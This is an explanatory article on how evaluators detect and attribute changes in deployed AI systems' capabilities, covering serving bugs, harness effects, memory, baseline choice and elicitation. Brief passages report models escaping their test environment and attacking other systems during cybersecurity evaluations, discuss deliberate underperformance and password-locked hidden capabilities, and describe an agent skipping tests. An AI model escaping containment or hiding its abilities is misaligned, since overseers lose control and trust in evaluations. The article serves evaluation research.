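# Detecting and attributing changes in an AI system's capabilities after deployment

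## What a deployed AI system consists of and what counts as its capability

Detecting and attributing capability change is a branch of AI evaluation concerned with whether an AI system already in use can do more, less or different things than when it was last tested, and why. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The public uses them as chatbots, coding assistants or agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers and government institutes test the systems before release, and the results help determine whether a system is released and with what safeguards.

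A test result describes an AI system as it was when tested. Later, the developer may rewrite its instructions, move it to different chips or connect it to new tools, and the system may store notes from many conversations. These changes can raise or lower its abilities, often while the product name stays the same. Detecting a change means showing that two measurements differ by more than chance. Attributing it means showing which component or event caused the difference, which requires a list of the components.

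### Model and system

The model is the trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training sets. The system that people use consists of the model and its serving software, instructions, tools, memory and scaffold. The scaffold, which many writers call the "harness", is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its tools and manages its context. The context is the text the model receives at each step.

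Official vocabulary is less settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Many of the "AI model" definitions explained the model only by its place in a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This is close to the usage above.

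The boundary between a model and the system around it has had legal consequences. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat for producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had elicited the output. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to the product, although the data may well have remained in the model's weights.

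### What can change after release

The developer can replace the weights through a new training run or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Such a change often comes with a new version name, but changes to the other parts often do not.

Serving software is the layer that runs the model on chips and passes requests to it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this layer can fail. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine adjustment on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding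 assistant, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The other two bugs affected how the software chose tokens (words or parts of words). A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. One bug was a misconfiguration that gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai characters appeared in English answers. The other was a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which an older workaround had hidden. Some operations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes left that token out of the draw. When engineers fixed this mismatch, they removed the workaround and exposed the fault. Anthropic attributes the whole episode to infrastructure,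 and nobody had retrained the model.

Instructions and settings form the next layer. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes, two of them to instructions or settings. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from this second change, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

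The remaining change was in the scaffold, which was supposed to clear old reasoning from the context once after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every turn after that, so the model continued working with no record of why it had taken its earlier steps. The three changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, because all three were in the products built around the models.

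How much the scaffold matters in general is open to dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a smaller benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when only the scaffold changed. This is a position paper, and its examples are not a random sample. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports much smaller gaps for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose mean score on 274 general tasks stayed between 69.83 and 73.08 across five scaffolds. However, the share of tasks with a full score, judging by the column headings, ranged from 23% to 32%. The scaffold therefore makes little difference here if an evaluator gives partial credit, but a larger one if only perfect work counts.

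Memory is information that the system writes during use and reads back in later sessions, without any change to its weights. It can continue to affect behaviour after the instructions in place when it was written have changed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) edited an assistant's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the original text. The assistant's decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0 on a roughly ten-point scale, then fell only to 5.4 after the restoration. This evidence is thin because the experiment used five tasks and one small model, with another model as judge. The stored conversations also included users asking for speed, so the memories might have made the assistant more decisive regardless of its self-description.

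The environment is outside the system and consists of the files, websites, other programs and people the system deals with. An assistant that answers questions from the web can give a worse answer this month than last month because a page has moved. Anthropic's engineers have also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, though they have not formally measured the effect.

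### A test score as a function of its parts

Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, two engineers at Google, describe developers whose overall benchmark result shifts by a few points and who cannot tell what caused the shift. It helps to write down everything the score depends on:

*Y* = *f*(*W*, *S*, *I*, *H*, *M*, *E*; *T*, *B*, *G*) + *ε*

| Symbol | What it stands for |
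|---|---|
| *Y* | the score in one run of the test |
| *W* | the model's weights |
| *S* | serving software: numerical precision, routing, sampling of tokens |
| *I* | instructions and settings, such as the system prompt and reasoning effort |
| *H* | the scaffold (harness) and its tools |
| *M* | memory carried over from earlier sessions |
| *E* | the environment in which the system works |
| *T* | the task set |
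| *B* | the computing budget: time, tokens, attempts, processor and memory limits |
| *G* | the grader: the program, model or person that decides what counts as success |
| *ε* | random variation from run to run |

The first five symbols inside the brackets make up the system, *E* is its surroundings, and the three after the semicolon belong to the test. The function *f* is the average score that this exact setup would reach over endless repetitions, and *ε* is the difference between that average and the score from a single run, which can be considerable. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of trials has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three times in a row. A failure today after a success last month may therefore be due to chance alone.

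An agent's computing budget affects its measured capability but is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings for processor and memory limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that point, the agent began to solve tasks it had failed under tighter limits, because it could install large packages or run tests that needed more memory. On the less demanding SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

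Test designers also change these features. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated time, processor and memory limits, repaired some tasks and dropped others that had become too easy, so both *T* and *B* changed between versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A different grader *G* would have passed the same conduct.

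For a comparison over time, let the subscript 0 mark the entry baseline (the measurement at the start of use) and 1 the later state:

*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ = *f*(*W*₁, *S*₁, *I*₁, *H*₁, *M*₁, *E*₁; *T*₁, *B*₁, *G*₁) − *f*(*W*₀, *S*₀, *I*₀, *H*₀, *M*₀, *E*₀; *T*₀, *B*₀, *G*₀) + (*ε*₁ − *ε*₀)

If the tasks, budget and grader are the same on both occasions, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the system or its environment. If they differ, the score may change even though the system has not. In practice, evaluators cannot always observe each term, let alone hold it constant. For example, *H* controls part of *I* when an agent tool adjusts reasoning effort on its own. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and agent tool, notes that some tools do this in ways that an outside evaluator can neither inspect nor correct.

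One also cannot simply add up the contributions of the parts. Zhang and colleagues divide the variation in scores across many pairings of model and harness into a part due to models, a part due to harnesses and an interaction, which is present when the same change of harness affects different models differently. The switch that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 34 points lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini by nearly 48. Models can also interact with the budget. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a full set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics out by hand and pass. Zhang and colleagues give a weaker example when they report that a search tool reversed the order of two models, which they take as a visible interaction. By their own figures, the tool added between 2.1 and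 2.2 points across models, and a gain that uniform can reverse the order of two models only if they were practically level beforehand or if one of them went without the tool.

### Capability, propensity, knowledge and affordance

A score records what a system did, which is separate from what it could do and what it tends to do. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms. Capabilities are what a system can potentially do, whether in general (planning many steps ahead) or in a field (helping with chemical synthesis). Propensities are what it tends to do under given conditions, such as when it refuses or how honest it is. Factual knowledge consists of particular pieces of information, and affordances are the tools, permissions and connections that make an action possible.

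A coding assistant with memory could change in four ways during three months at one company. First, it gains factual knowledge when someone pastes the customer database password into a chat and the assistant stores it in memory. The password opens only that database and becomes useless if the company changes it. Second, the assistant records a method for finding bugs that appear only when two processes run at the same time. This increases its capability because the method also helps with programs it has not seen before. Third, an administrator installs a tool that lets the assistant connect to databases. The tool is an affordance, and without it the assistant cannot connect, however much it knows about databases. Fourth, the assistant's propensity changes. It starts skipping the test suite when a user is in a hurry, though it can still test code as well as before and does so when asked.

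The assistant needs both the password and the connection to alter customer records. Once it has both, it would go from always failing a test that requires altering such records to routinely passing it, with no gain in skill. An evaluator who had only the score might report a new capability.

The line between capability and affordance is partly a convention, because a system with a database connection can do more than one without. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate the two because an affordance, such as a permission or a password, matters in specific situations, whereas a capability shows across a wide range of tasks. The distinction is also useful in practice, because the company can withdraw a permission in a minute but would find it harder to remove a lesson that has spread through hundreds of notes.

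A model's propensities are especially sensitive to the set-up around it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) relays a finding from OpenAI, whose models had broken out of their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised other systems. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the models' measured tendency to attack infrastructure outside the assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a production scaffold and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. These figures come from the developer itself. They measure how often the models made such attacks, and give no reason to think that the models had lost the ability to make them. A low score shows low capability only if the tester made a serious effort to draw out the best performance (elicitation).

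Regulation has begun to reflect the same distinctions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model providers to examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk alongside capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### Systems that learn after release

Developers cause most of the changes described so far, but some systems also change through use. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify these systems by where the learning takes place.

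A frozen system handles each query independently of the others. At the first level of continual learning (CL1), information accumulates within a session. A chatbot corrected on its third answer can use the correction in its fourth, but loses it when the session ends. The second level (CL2) adds a store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions, such as a chat application's memory, a file of working notes or a searchable collection of documents. In the notation above, *M* changes and *W* does not. At the third level (CL3), experience modifies the system's own parameters, in most proposals *W* itself. The levels can occur together, and their borders are a little blurred. For example, the paper lists document retrieval under CL2 but assigns updating a retrieval index to CL3.

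CL1 is present in practically every chat application, and memory features have made CL2 common too. CL3 remains a research subject. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described continual learning at scale in frontier models (the most capable ones) as still some way off. Fazl Barez, who wrote that piece and co-authored the paper on trajectories, uses the term "continual learning" there only for changes to the weights, because a stored document that causes harm can be deleted, but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Today's assistants do not learn in deployment by his definition, though most of them do by the broader one. Both definitions leave out new version releases, and the broader one also expressly excludes one-off fine-tuning by users, so the three levels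 do not cover every way a deployed system can change.

Conventional testing assumes what Pacchiardi and colleagues call temporal and user invariance, which means that, given the same input, a released system produces the same probability distribution of outputs for every user and at all times. Two people who ask the same question may get different wording, but the odds of each possible answer are the same for both. Pacchiardi and colleagues write *z*ₛ,ₜ for the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s*, which includes earlier exchanges, memories and weights. The output for an input *x* then follows the distribution *p*(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*). In a frozen system, the state always equals its starting value *z*₀,₀, so the output distribution depends only on *x* and test results for one copy apply to every copy.

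Even a system that does not learn from use may not perform the same for every customer. During the routing error of August 2025, two customers could send the same request to Claude Sonnet 4 in the same minute and get answers of different quality, and sticky routing could make the difference persist for hours. Repairing the fault ended that difference for everyone, but memory makes assistants diverge by design. Each user's assistant builds up its own store, and resetting them all to a common state would destroy what people value in the feature. A pre-release test with an empty memory examines the assistant a new customer meets on the first day, which differs from the one a customer of two years has long been using. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how a system changes as it accumulates experience, in addition to testing it at release.

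## Choosing the entry baseline

Any claim that a deployed system has changed depends on what was measured earlier. Suppose a software company starts using a coding agent in January and wants to know in July whether it has become better or worse. In January the company could test the model alone, the agent as the vendor ships it, the agent after specialists have tuned it for top performance, or the agent after some weeks of work on the company's own code. These tests can give very different scores for the same model weights, so the choice of test can change what the company finds in July.

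### Four candidate baselines

The bare model has only a short prompt and the minimal software needed to run it. Testing it comes closest to isolating the weights, so it suits an evaluator who suspects that the developer has altered them, but it is a poor guide to what a complete agent can do. METR (2024), which tests how well AI systems work autonomously, ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The base version, which had learned only to predict text, solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, solved 30%. An evaluator who uses the base version as the baseline will count capabilities that OpenAI had already built in as later change.

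Better prompting may not close the gap between a bare model and a scaffolded one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce, without a scaffold, what a teacher model achieved with one. Models the same size as the teacher did worse than the scaffolded teacher, but larger models, longer chains of reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the gap. Under an unproven assumption of complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰), a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that no model limited to a short chain of reasoning can solve.

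The product as shipped, with the vendor's default instructions, tools and settings and an empty memory, is the right baseline for a customer who asks whether the service is still as good as the one they bought. However, vendors choose defaults for cost and speed as well as quality. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, the product got worse while the model's ability stayed the same. A customer also can't safely take a baseline from the research literature. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 12,202 papers, found that the systems tested were a median of 10.45 points behind the best ones available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

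The best-elicited system is what specialists get after working on the prompts, tools, number of attempts and perhaps fine-tuning. Safety decisions need this baseline because a determined attacker will not stop at the default settings. But the result depends heavily on who did the work. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. They note that the scaffolds behind such top scores almost always differ from one result to the next. If one team tunes the agent in January and another in July, their scores will differ partly because the teams do.

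The fourth candidate is the system after a settling-in period at the user's site, when administrators have connected the tools and the memory holds some useful notes. It suits a company that wants to know whether the agent is still as good as when the staff came to rely on it. But this baseline hides any gain or loss that occurs during the settling-in period. If an agent scores 60% on delivery, 70% at the end of February and 72% in July, the company will report a gain of 12 points measured from delivery but only 2 measured from the end of February. The end of the settling-in period is also arbitrary, so a company that picks it after seeing the scores can choose a date that favors the result it wants.

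### Why a higher score need not mean a more capable system

None of the four baselines measures capability directly, and the reason can be set out in premises:

1. A score is a lower bound on capability. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks is able to solve at least 40%, but it may have failed the others because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a tight limit on tokens.
2. How close the bound comes to the true capability depends on the elicitation effort.
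3. Effort usually grows between two tests, as testers learn what works.
4. Therefore a later score can be higher than an earlier one although the system has become no more capable.

Let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be the system's capability on the first and second test dates, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ its scores. Each score is a lower limit on capability, so *C*₀ ≥ *s*₀ and *C*₁ ≥ *s*₁. Even if *s*₁ is much larger than *s*₀, *C*₁ may equal *C*₀ or be lower. To conclude that capability rose, the evaluator needs an upper limit on *C*₀, which *s*₀ does not provide.

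A company that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simple scaffold in January and the best public one in July would see the score rise from 33% to 62%, even though the weights were identical. The change of scaffold could even hide a decline. If a fault in the serving software had meanwhile lowered the score by 10 points, the July result would be 52%, and the company would still report a gain of 19 points.

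The first premise needs some qualification because leaked answers, a lenient grader or luck can push a score above what the system can do. The number of tries also matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A score that counts any correct answer is a lower bound on what the system can do with many tries and someone to pick the right answer, which is more help than most users have. If the model deliberately underperformed, the score would be even further below what it can do with that help.

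Evaluators widely accept the second premise. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds. The third premise is a generalisation with exceptions. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest, so effort can vary even within one study. Effort can also fall over time. If a company pays specialists for a thorough test in January and then runs a cheap automatic check every month, it may find an apparent loss of capability that comes entirely from the less thorough testing.

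### Gains without a new training run

How much the argument matters in practice depends on how far better elicitation can raise a score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first broad estimate. It reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial large training run and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of these techniques change the model's weights, but at a small fraction of the cost of the initial training.

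Because a point on one benchmark is not worth the same as a point on another, they converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation spent on training. The result is the compute-equivalent gain, which they obtain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
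3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One technique, for example, picks the best of many solutions to a math problem by using a second model trained to check each step. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points compared with using a checker trained only on final answers. On the same problems, a smaller model scored 52% and a model trained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 72%, a difference of 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

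Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, although a few techniques made the model need 100 times or more as much compute to run. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments, however. They took the numbers from papers by the techniques' developers, who had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. A high gain can also mean that extra training compute barely improves performance on the task. On one mathematics benchmark their logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1,200,000, and they concede that some of these estimates look implausible. The measure often can't be applied to agents, because no amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web.

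The figures are dated because they come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and developers have long since made several of the techniques standard, especially instruction training. An evaluator today cannot add such a gain to a product that already contains it. The practical advice is less dated. Davidson and colleagues recommended treating measured dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and setting a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a system reaches the level of concern. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and a threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks.

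METR designed its 2024 study to help decide how large such a buffer should be. The study used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, server repair, estimation and questions that required web searches. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the success rate had levelled off. METR's researchers compared OpenAI's successive versions of GPT-4, then tried to improve on the June 2023 version themselves by rewriting the prompts and adding tools. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them.

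| Set-up | Tasks solved (with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base version, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

METR's own 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and METR tentatively concluded that a model already trained to act as an agent is hard to improve much further. It cautioned that its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base version, which probably exaggerated OpenAI's 26-point gain, and that they could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, which may have held down their own gain. Two ready-made open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so an unlucky choice of scaffold can also lower a score.

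Later results do not support the tentative conclusion as a general rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been trained to follow instructions, yet its two scores differ by 29 points. In that case, many outside teams had competed on a public leaderboard, using prompts written for that benchmark and more computing per task, whereas one team had produced METR's 8 points. How close a score comes to a model's capability therefore depends partly on how many people have tried to raise it.

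Starace tested three scaffolds with five models of 2025 and 2026 on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each. He had published his predictions beforehand. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. He had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Claude model he tested gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on these questions. Structure alone accounts for only part of the 28-point gap, because the simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode, which most customers would leave on.

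McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute kept the scaffold fixed and changed the computing budget. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than the benchmarks usually allow, and ran each task five times in each of two conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
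| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so a single problem is worth more than 8 points. A benchmark with a flat result in this table may still leave room for better elicitation. Extra tokens barely changed scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but the best result after repeated submissions was 14.4 points higher than the first. Part of that gain comes from the scoring method, since keeping the best of several answers can only raise a score. Even so, an evaluator who had tried only a larger token budget in January would have wrongly concluded that the system was close to its limit.

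### Equal effort on both dates

Spending the same effort in January and July helps answer the lower-bound argument. But whether "the same effort" means the same scaffold, budget or number of working hours, some of the remaining difference could still come from something other than the system.

The same scaffold may suit one model and hold back another. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used one basic scaffold for most of its models. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from the environment, so the researchers gave them different scaffolds. The study would probably have understated these two models' abilities otherwise. But part of the measured difference between them and the other models may now come from the scaffolds.

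Equal budgets can mislead because newer models often make better use of large ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A small budget would hide much of that difference, even if it were the same on both dates. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range.

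Equal hours fail for a different reason. Good methods often become known only later. Asking a model to reason step by step requires no training, but the method became widely known only in 2022. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain above 9 on many benchmarks. A team that spent a month on a model in 2021 and another month on the same model in 2023 would have gotten much better results the second time.

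The company can fix this if it kept a January snapshot that it can still run. In July, it applies the newly found method to both that snapshot and the current system. The figures below are invented, except for the first row, which shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores, rounded.

| | Method known in January | Method found by July |
|---|---|---|
| January snapshot | 33% | 62% |
| July system | 36% | 64% |

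Under its original plan, the company would have compared 33% with 64% and reported a gain of 31 points. When both versions are tested with the same method, the gain is 3 points with the old method and 2 with the new one. Running both versions in the same week also controls for anything else that has changed.

The two columns will sometimes show different changes. Suppose the July system scored 80% with the new method and still 36% with the old one. The system has gained an ability that only the new method brings out, and the company should report both comparisons, since an average would describe neither. The company should expect such cases, because larger models often benefit more from a new technique than smaller ones do. Next year's methods may also reveal a difference between two states of the system that look identical under every method known today. The company cannot fill in the top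 right cell without the January snapshot, however carefully it tests in July.

### Memory, diverging copies and bad spells

Testing can change a system that has memory. If the company gives its agent 200 tasks in January and the agent stores notes on them, those notes may raise its score on the same tasks in July. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend suspending the system's learning whenever evaluators test it. This protects the memory but can lower the score, because an agent that normally writes notes during a long task has to work without them. It is usually better to copy the whole system, let the copy take notes as usual, and delete it after each run. The copy also needs its own files and accounts, because otherwise traces of the test remain in the company's code or ticket system even when the agent's memory is clean.

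A second difficulty is that agents with memory diverge in use. If 40 departments each have their own agent, then after six months the baseline for the product in use is a distribution of 40 capability levels. Suppose the agents' scores average 64% with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the company tests one randomly chosen agent in March and another in July, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11 points. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 10 points or more would appear in about 38% of such comparisons even if no agent had changed. The company should therefore test the same agents twice if it wants to know how agents change, and a random sample of them if it wants to know how the product performs overall.

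Even a good sample might miss something. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in what two instances experience could grow over time, as small errors do in a weather forecast. Instances could also settle into several stable patterns, in which case a trial run that ends in one pattern gives no information about the others. They consider both plausible but demonstrate neither in a deployed assistant. No number of well-behaved trials can rule the problem out, though two diverging copies are enough to show that it exists.

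The third difficulty arises when a company takes its baseline because things are going badly. Scores fluctuate, and an unusually low one tends to be followed by one closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose an unchanging agent averages 70% on a weekly test, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The company investigates the first time a result falls below 65% and uses that result as its baseline. Results below 65% average 62.4%, while the next result will average 70%. Any change the company makes in between, such as a new prompt or a different vendor plan, will appear to raise the score by 7.6 points on average.

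A fresh test after the alarm solves this if the variation is random from week to week, but not if the poor results have a cause that lasts for several days, such as the routing errors that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. The same fault would then affect the fresh test, and its repair would later look like an improvement in the agent. The safest course is to set the baseline date before anyone has seen a score and to spread the runs over a week or two.

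### An agent whose notes are erased

If the company's agent has kept notes for six months and an administrator deletes them all in July, is the agent back at its baseline?

Suppose a company deploys an agent in January and deletes its memory in July. If the baseline is the product as shipped, the deletion returns the agent's memory to baseline. But the vendor may have changed the model, the serving software or the instructions since January. The agent's surroundings have changed too, partly through its own work. If it has written test scripts and documentation into the company's code, it will still find them after the deletion and may do better than it did in January. If the baseline is instead the settled system of late February, the agent may now do worse, because the deletion also removed the notes from its first weeks.

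With the best-elicited baseline, it is harder to tell whether the agent acquired anything during use, because the answer depends on what the notes contained. If they described a general method for finding bugs, the model could have used that method in January had someone put it in the prompt. The notes then worked as elicitation, and the high-effort score in January was too low. But if they recorded that the company's payment module fails on the last day of every month, no amount of skilful prompting in January would have produced that fact, so the agent did acquire something during use and lost it in July.

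The company can distinguish the two cases if it has kept a copy of the notes. It gives the notes to the January snapshot and repeats the January tests, along with some tasks from outside the company. Better results on the outside tasks suggest that the notes contain a method the January testers missed. If results improve only on the company's own tasks, the notes probably contain local knowledge.

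### What to record at entry

Most of these problems cannot be solved in July unless someone prepared for them in January. The most valuable thing to keep is a snapshot that the company can run again, including the model version, scaffold, tools, memory and a copy of the working files. A customer of a hosted service cannot store the weights, so it has to rely on the vendor to keep the old version available. It should at least request a fixed version by name, as Starace did for most of his models. He could not do this for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, because the name of a preview model does not guarantee a fixed version. Even when the model version is fixed, the vendor can still change the software that serves it.

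The settings should include everything someone else would need to repeat the test: prompts, reasoning effort, limits on tokens and time, software versions, the exact list of tasks and the grading rules. They should also include small repairs to the testing software. Starace, for example, documented a change he had to make before Gemini could combine web search with other tools.

An evaluator who keeps full transcripts can reinterpret a score later. Starace's records showed which attempts a software defect had spoiled, so he could compute the results with and without them. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was 14 points when he counted the spoiled attempts as failures and 28 when he left them out.

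If the transcripts also show how many tokens an agent had used when it solved each task, one expensive test yields the scores for all smaller budgets. For *N* runs, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens used up to that point. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × (the sum of *s*ᵢ over all runs with *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*)

Suppose one of four runs succeeds after 200,000 tokens, another after 900,000 and a third after 3 million, while the fourth never succeeds. The score is then 50% at a budget of 1 million tokens and 75% at 5 million. METR calculated its scores for smaller budgets this way, which was possible because its agents had no information about their token limit. An agent with that information may work differently when few tokens remain.

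The company should record two scores, similar to the low-elicitation and high-elicitation estimates that Pimpale and colleagues use. The low-effort score comes from a simple scaffold that anyone can rerun exactly, so it is better for detecting change. The high-effort score comes from the best set-up the testers could find, and is recorded with the hours they spent and the methods they tried. It gives a tighter lower bound on capability, and a later team can use the list of methods to see which of its own ideas are new and need testing on the old snapshot.

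Both tests need several runs, because a single run doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per task in each condition, and Starace used three. If five runs in January score 58%, 61%, 63%, 64% and 66%, a single score of 66% in July is no evidence of improvement, but a company that had kept only the first January score would record an 8-point gain.

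## New ability, hidden ability and changed behaviour

Suppose a company has a good baseline and repeats the test with the same tasks, budget and grader, but the score drops by more than chance would explain. The system may have lost an ability. It may still have the ability but no longer show it because new instructions, a safety filter or further training suppress it. Or it may solve the tasks as well as before but present its answers in a form the grader rejects. A higher score can have the same three explanations in reverse. The company needs to know which explanation applies because a few lines of code can fix a format problem and a better prompt may bring back a suppressed ability, but a lost ability calls for a different model.

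*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) offers useful informal definitions. A system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under at least one reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that brings it out, so a developer can know about a capability that is hidden from a customer.

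A score is only a lower bound, so a system that fails with one prompt may still have the ability, and a single better prompt can prove that it does. The definitions leave out abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, but an evaluator still has to consider them if users can fine-tune the model.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts, with settings that kept random variation low. One test asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step.

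In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. *GPT-4 Isn’t 95.2% Worse Now*, a blog post by tercmd, gives GPT-4's drop on this test as 95.2 points. The breakdown in the final version implies that the June snapshot recognised only 2.4% of the primes, so the March score would have been 97.6%.

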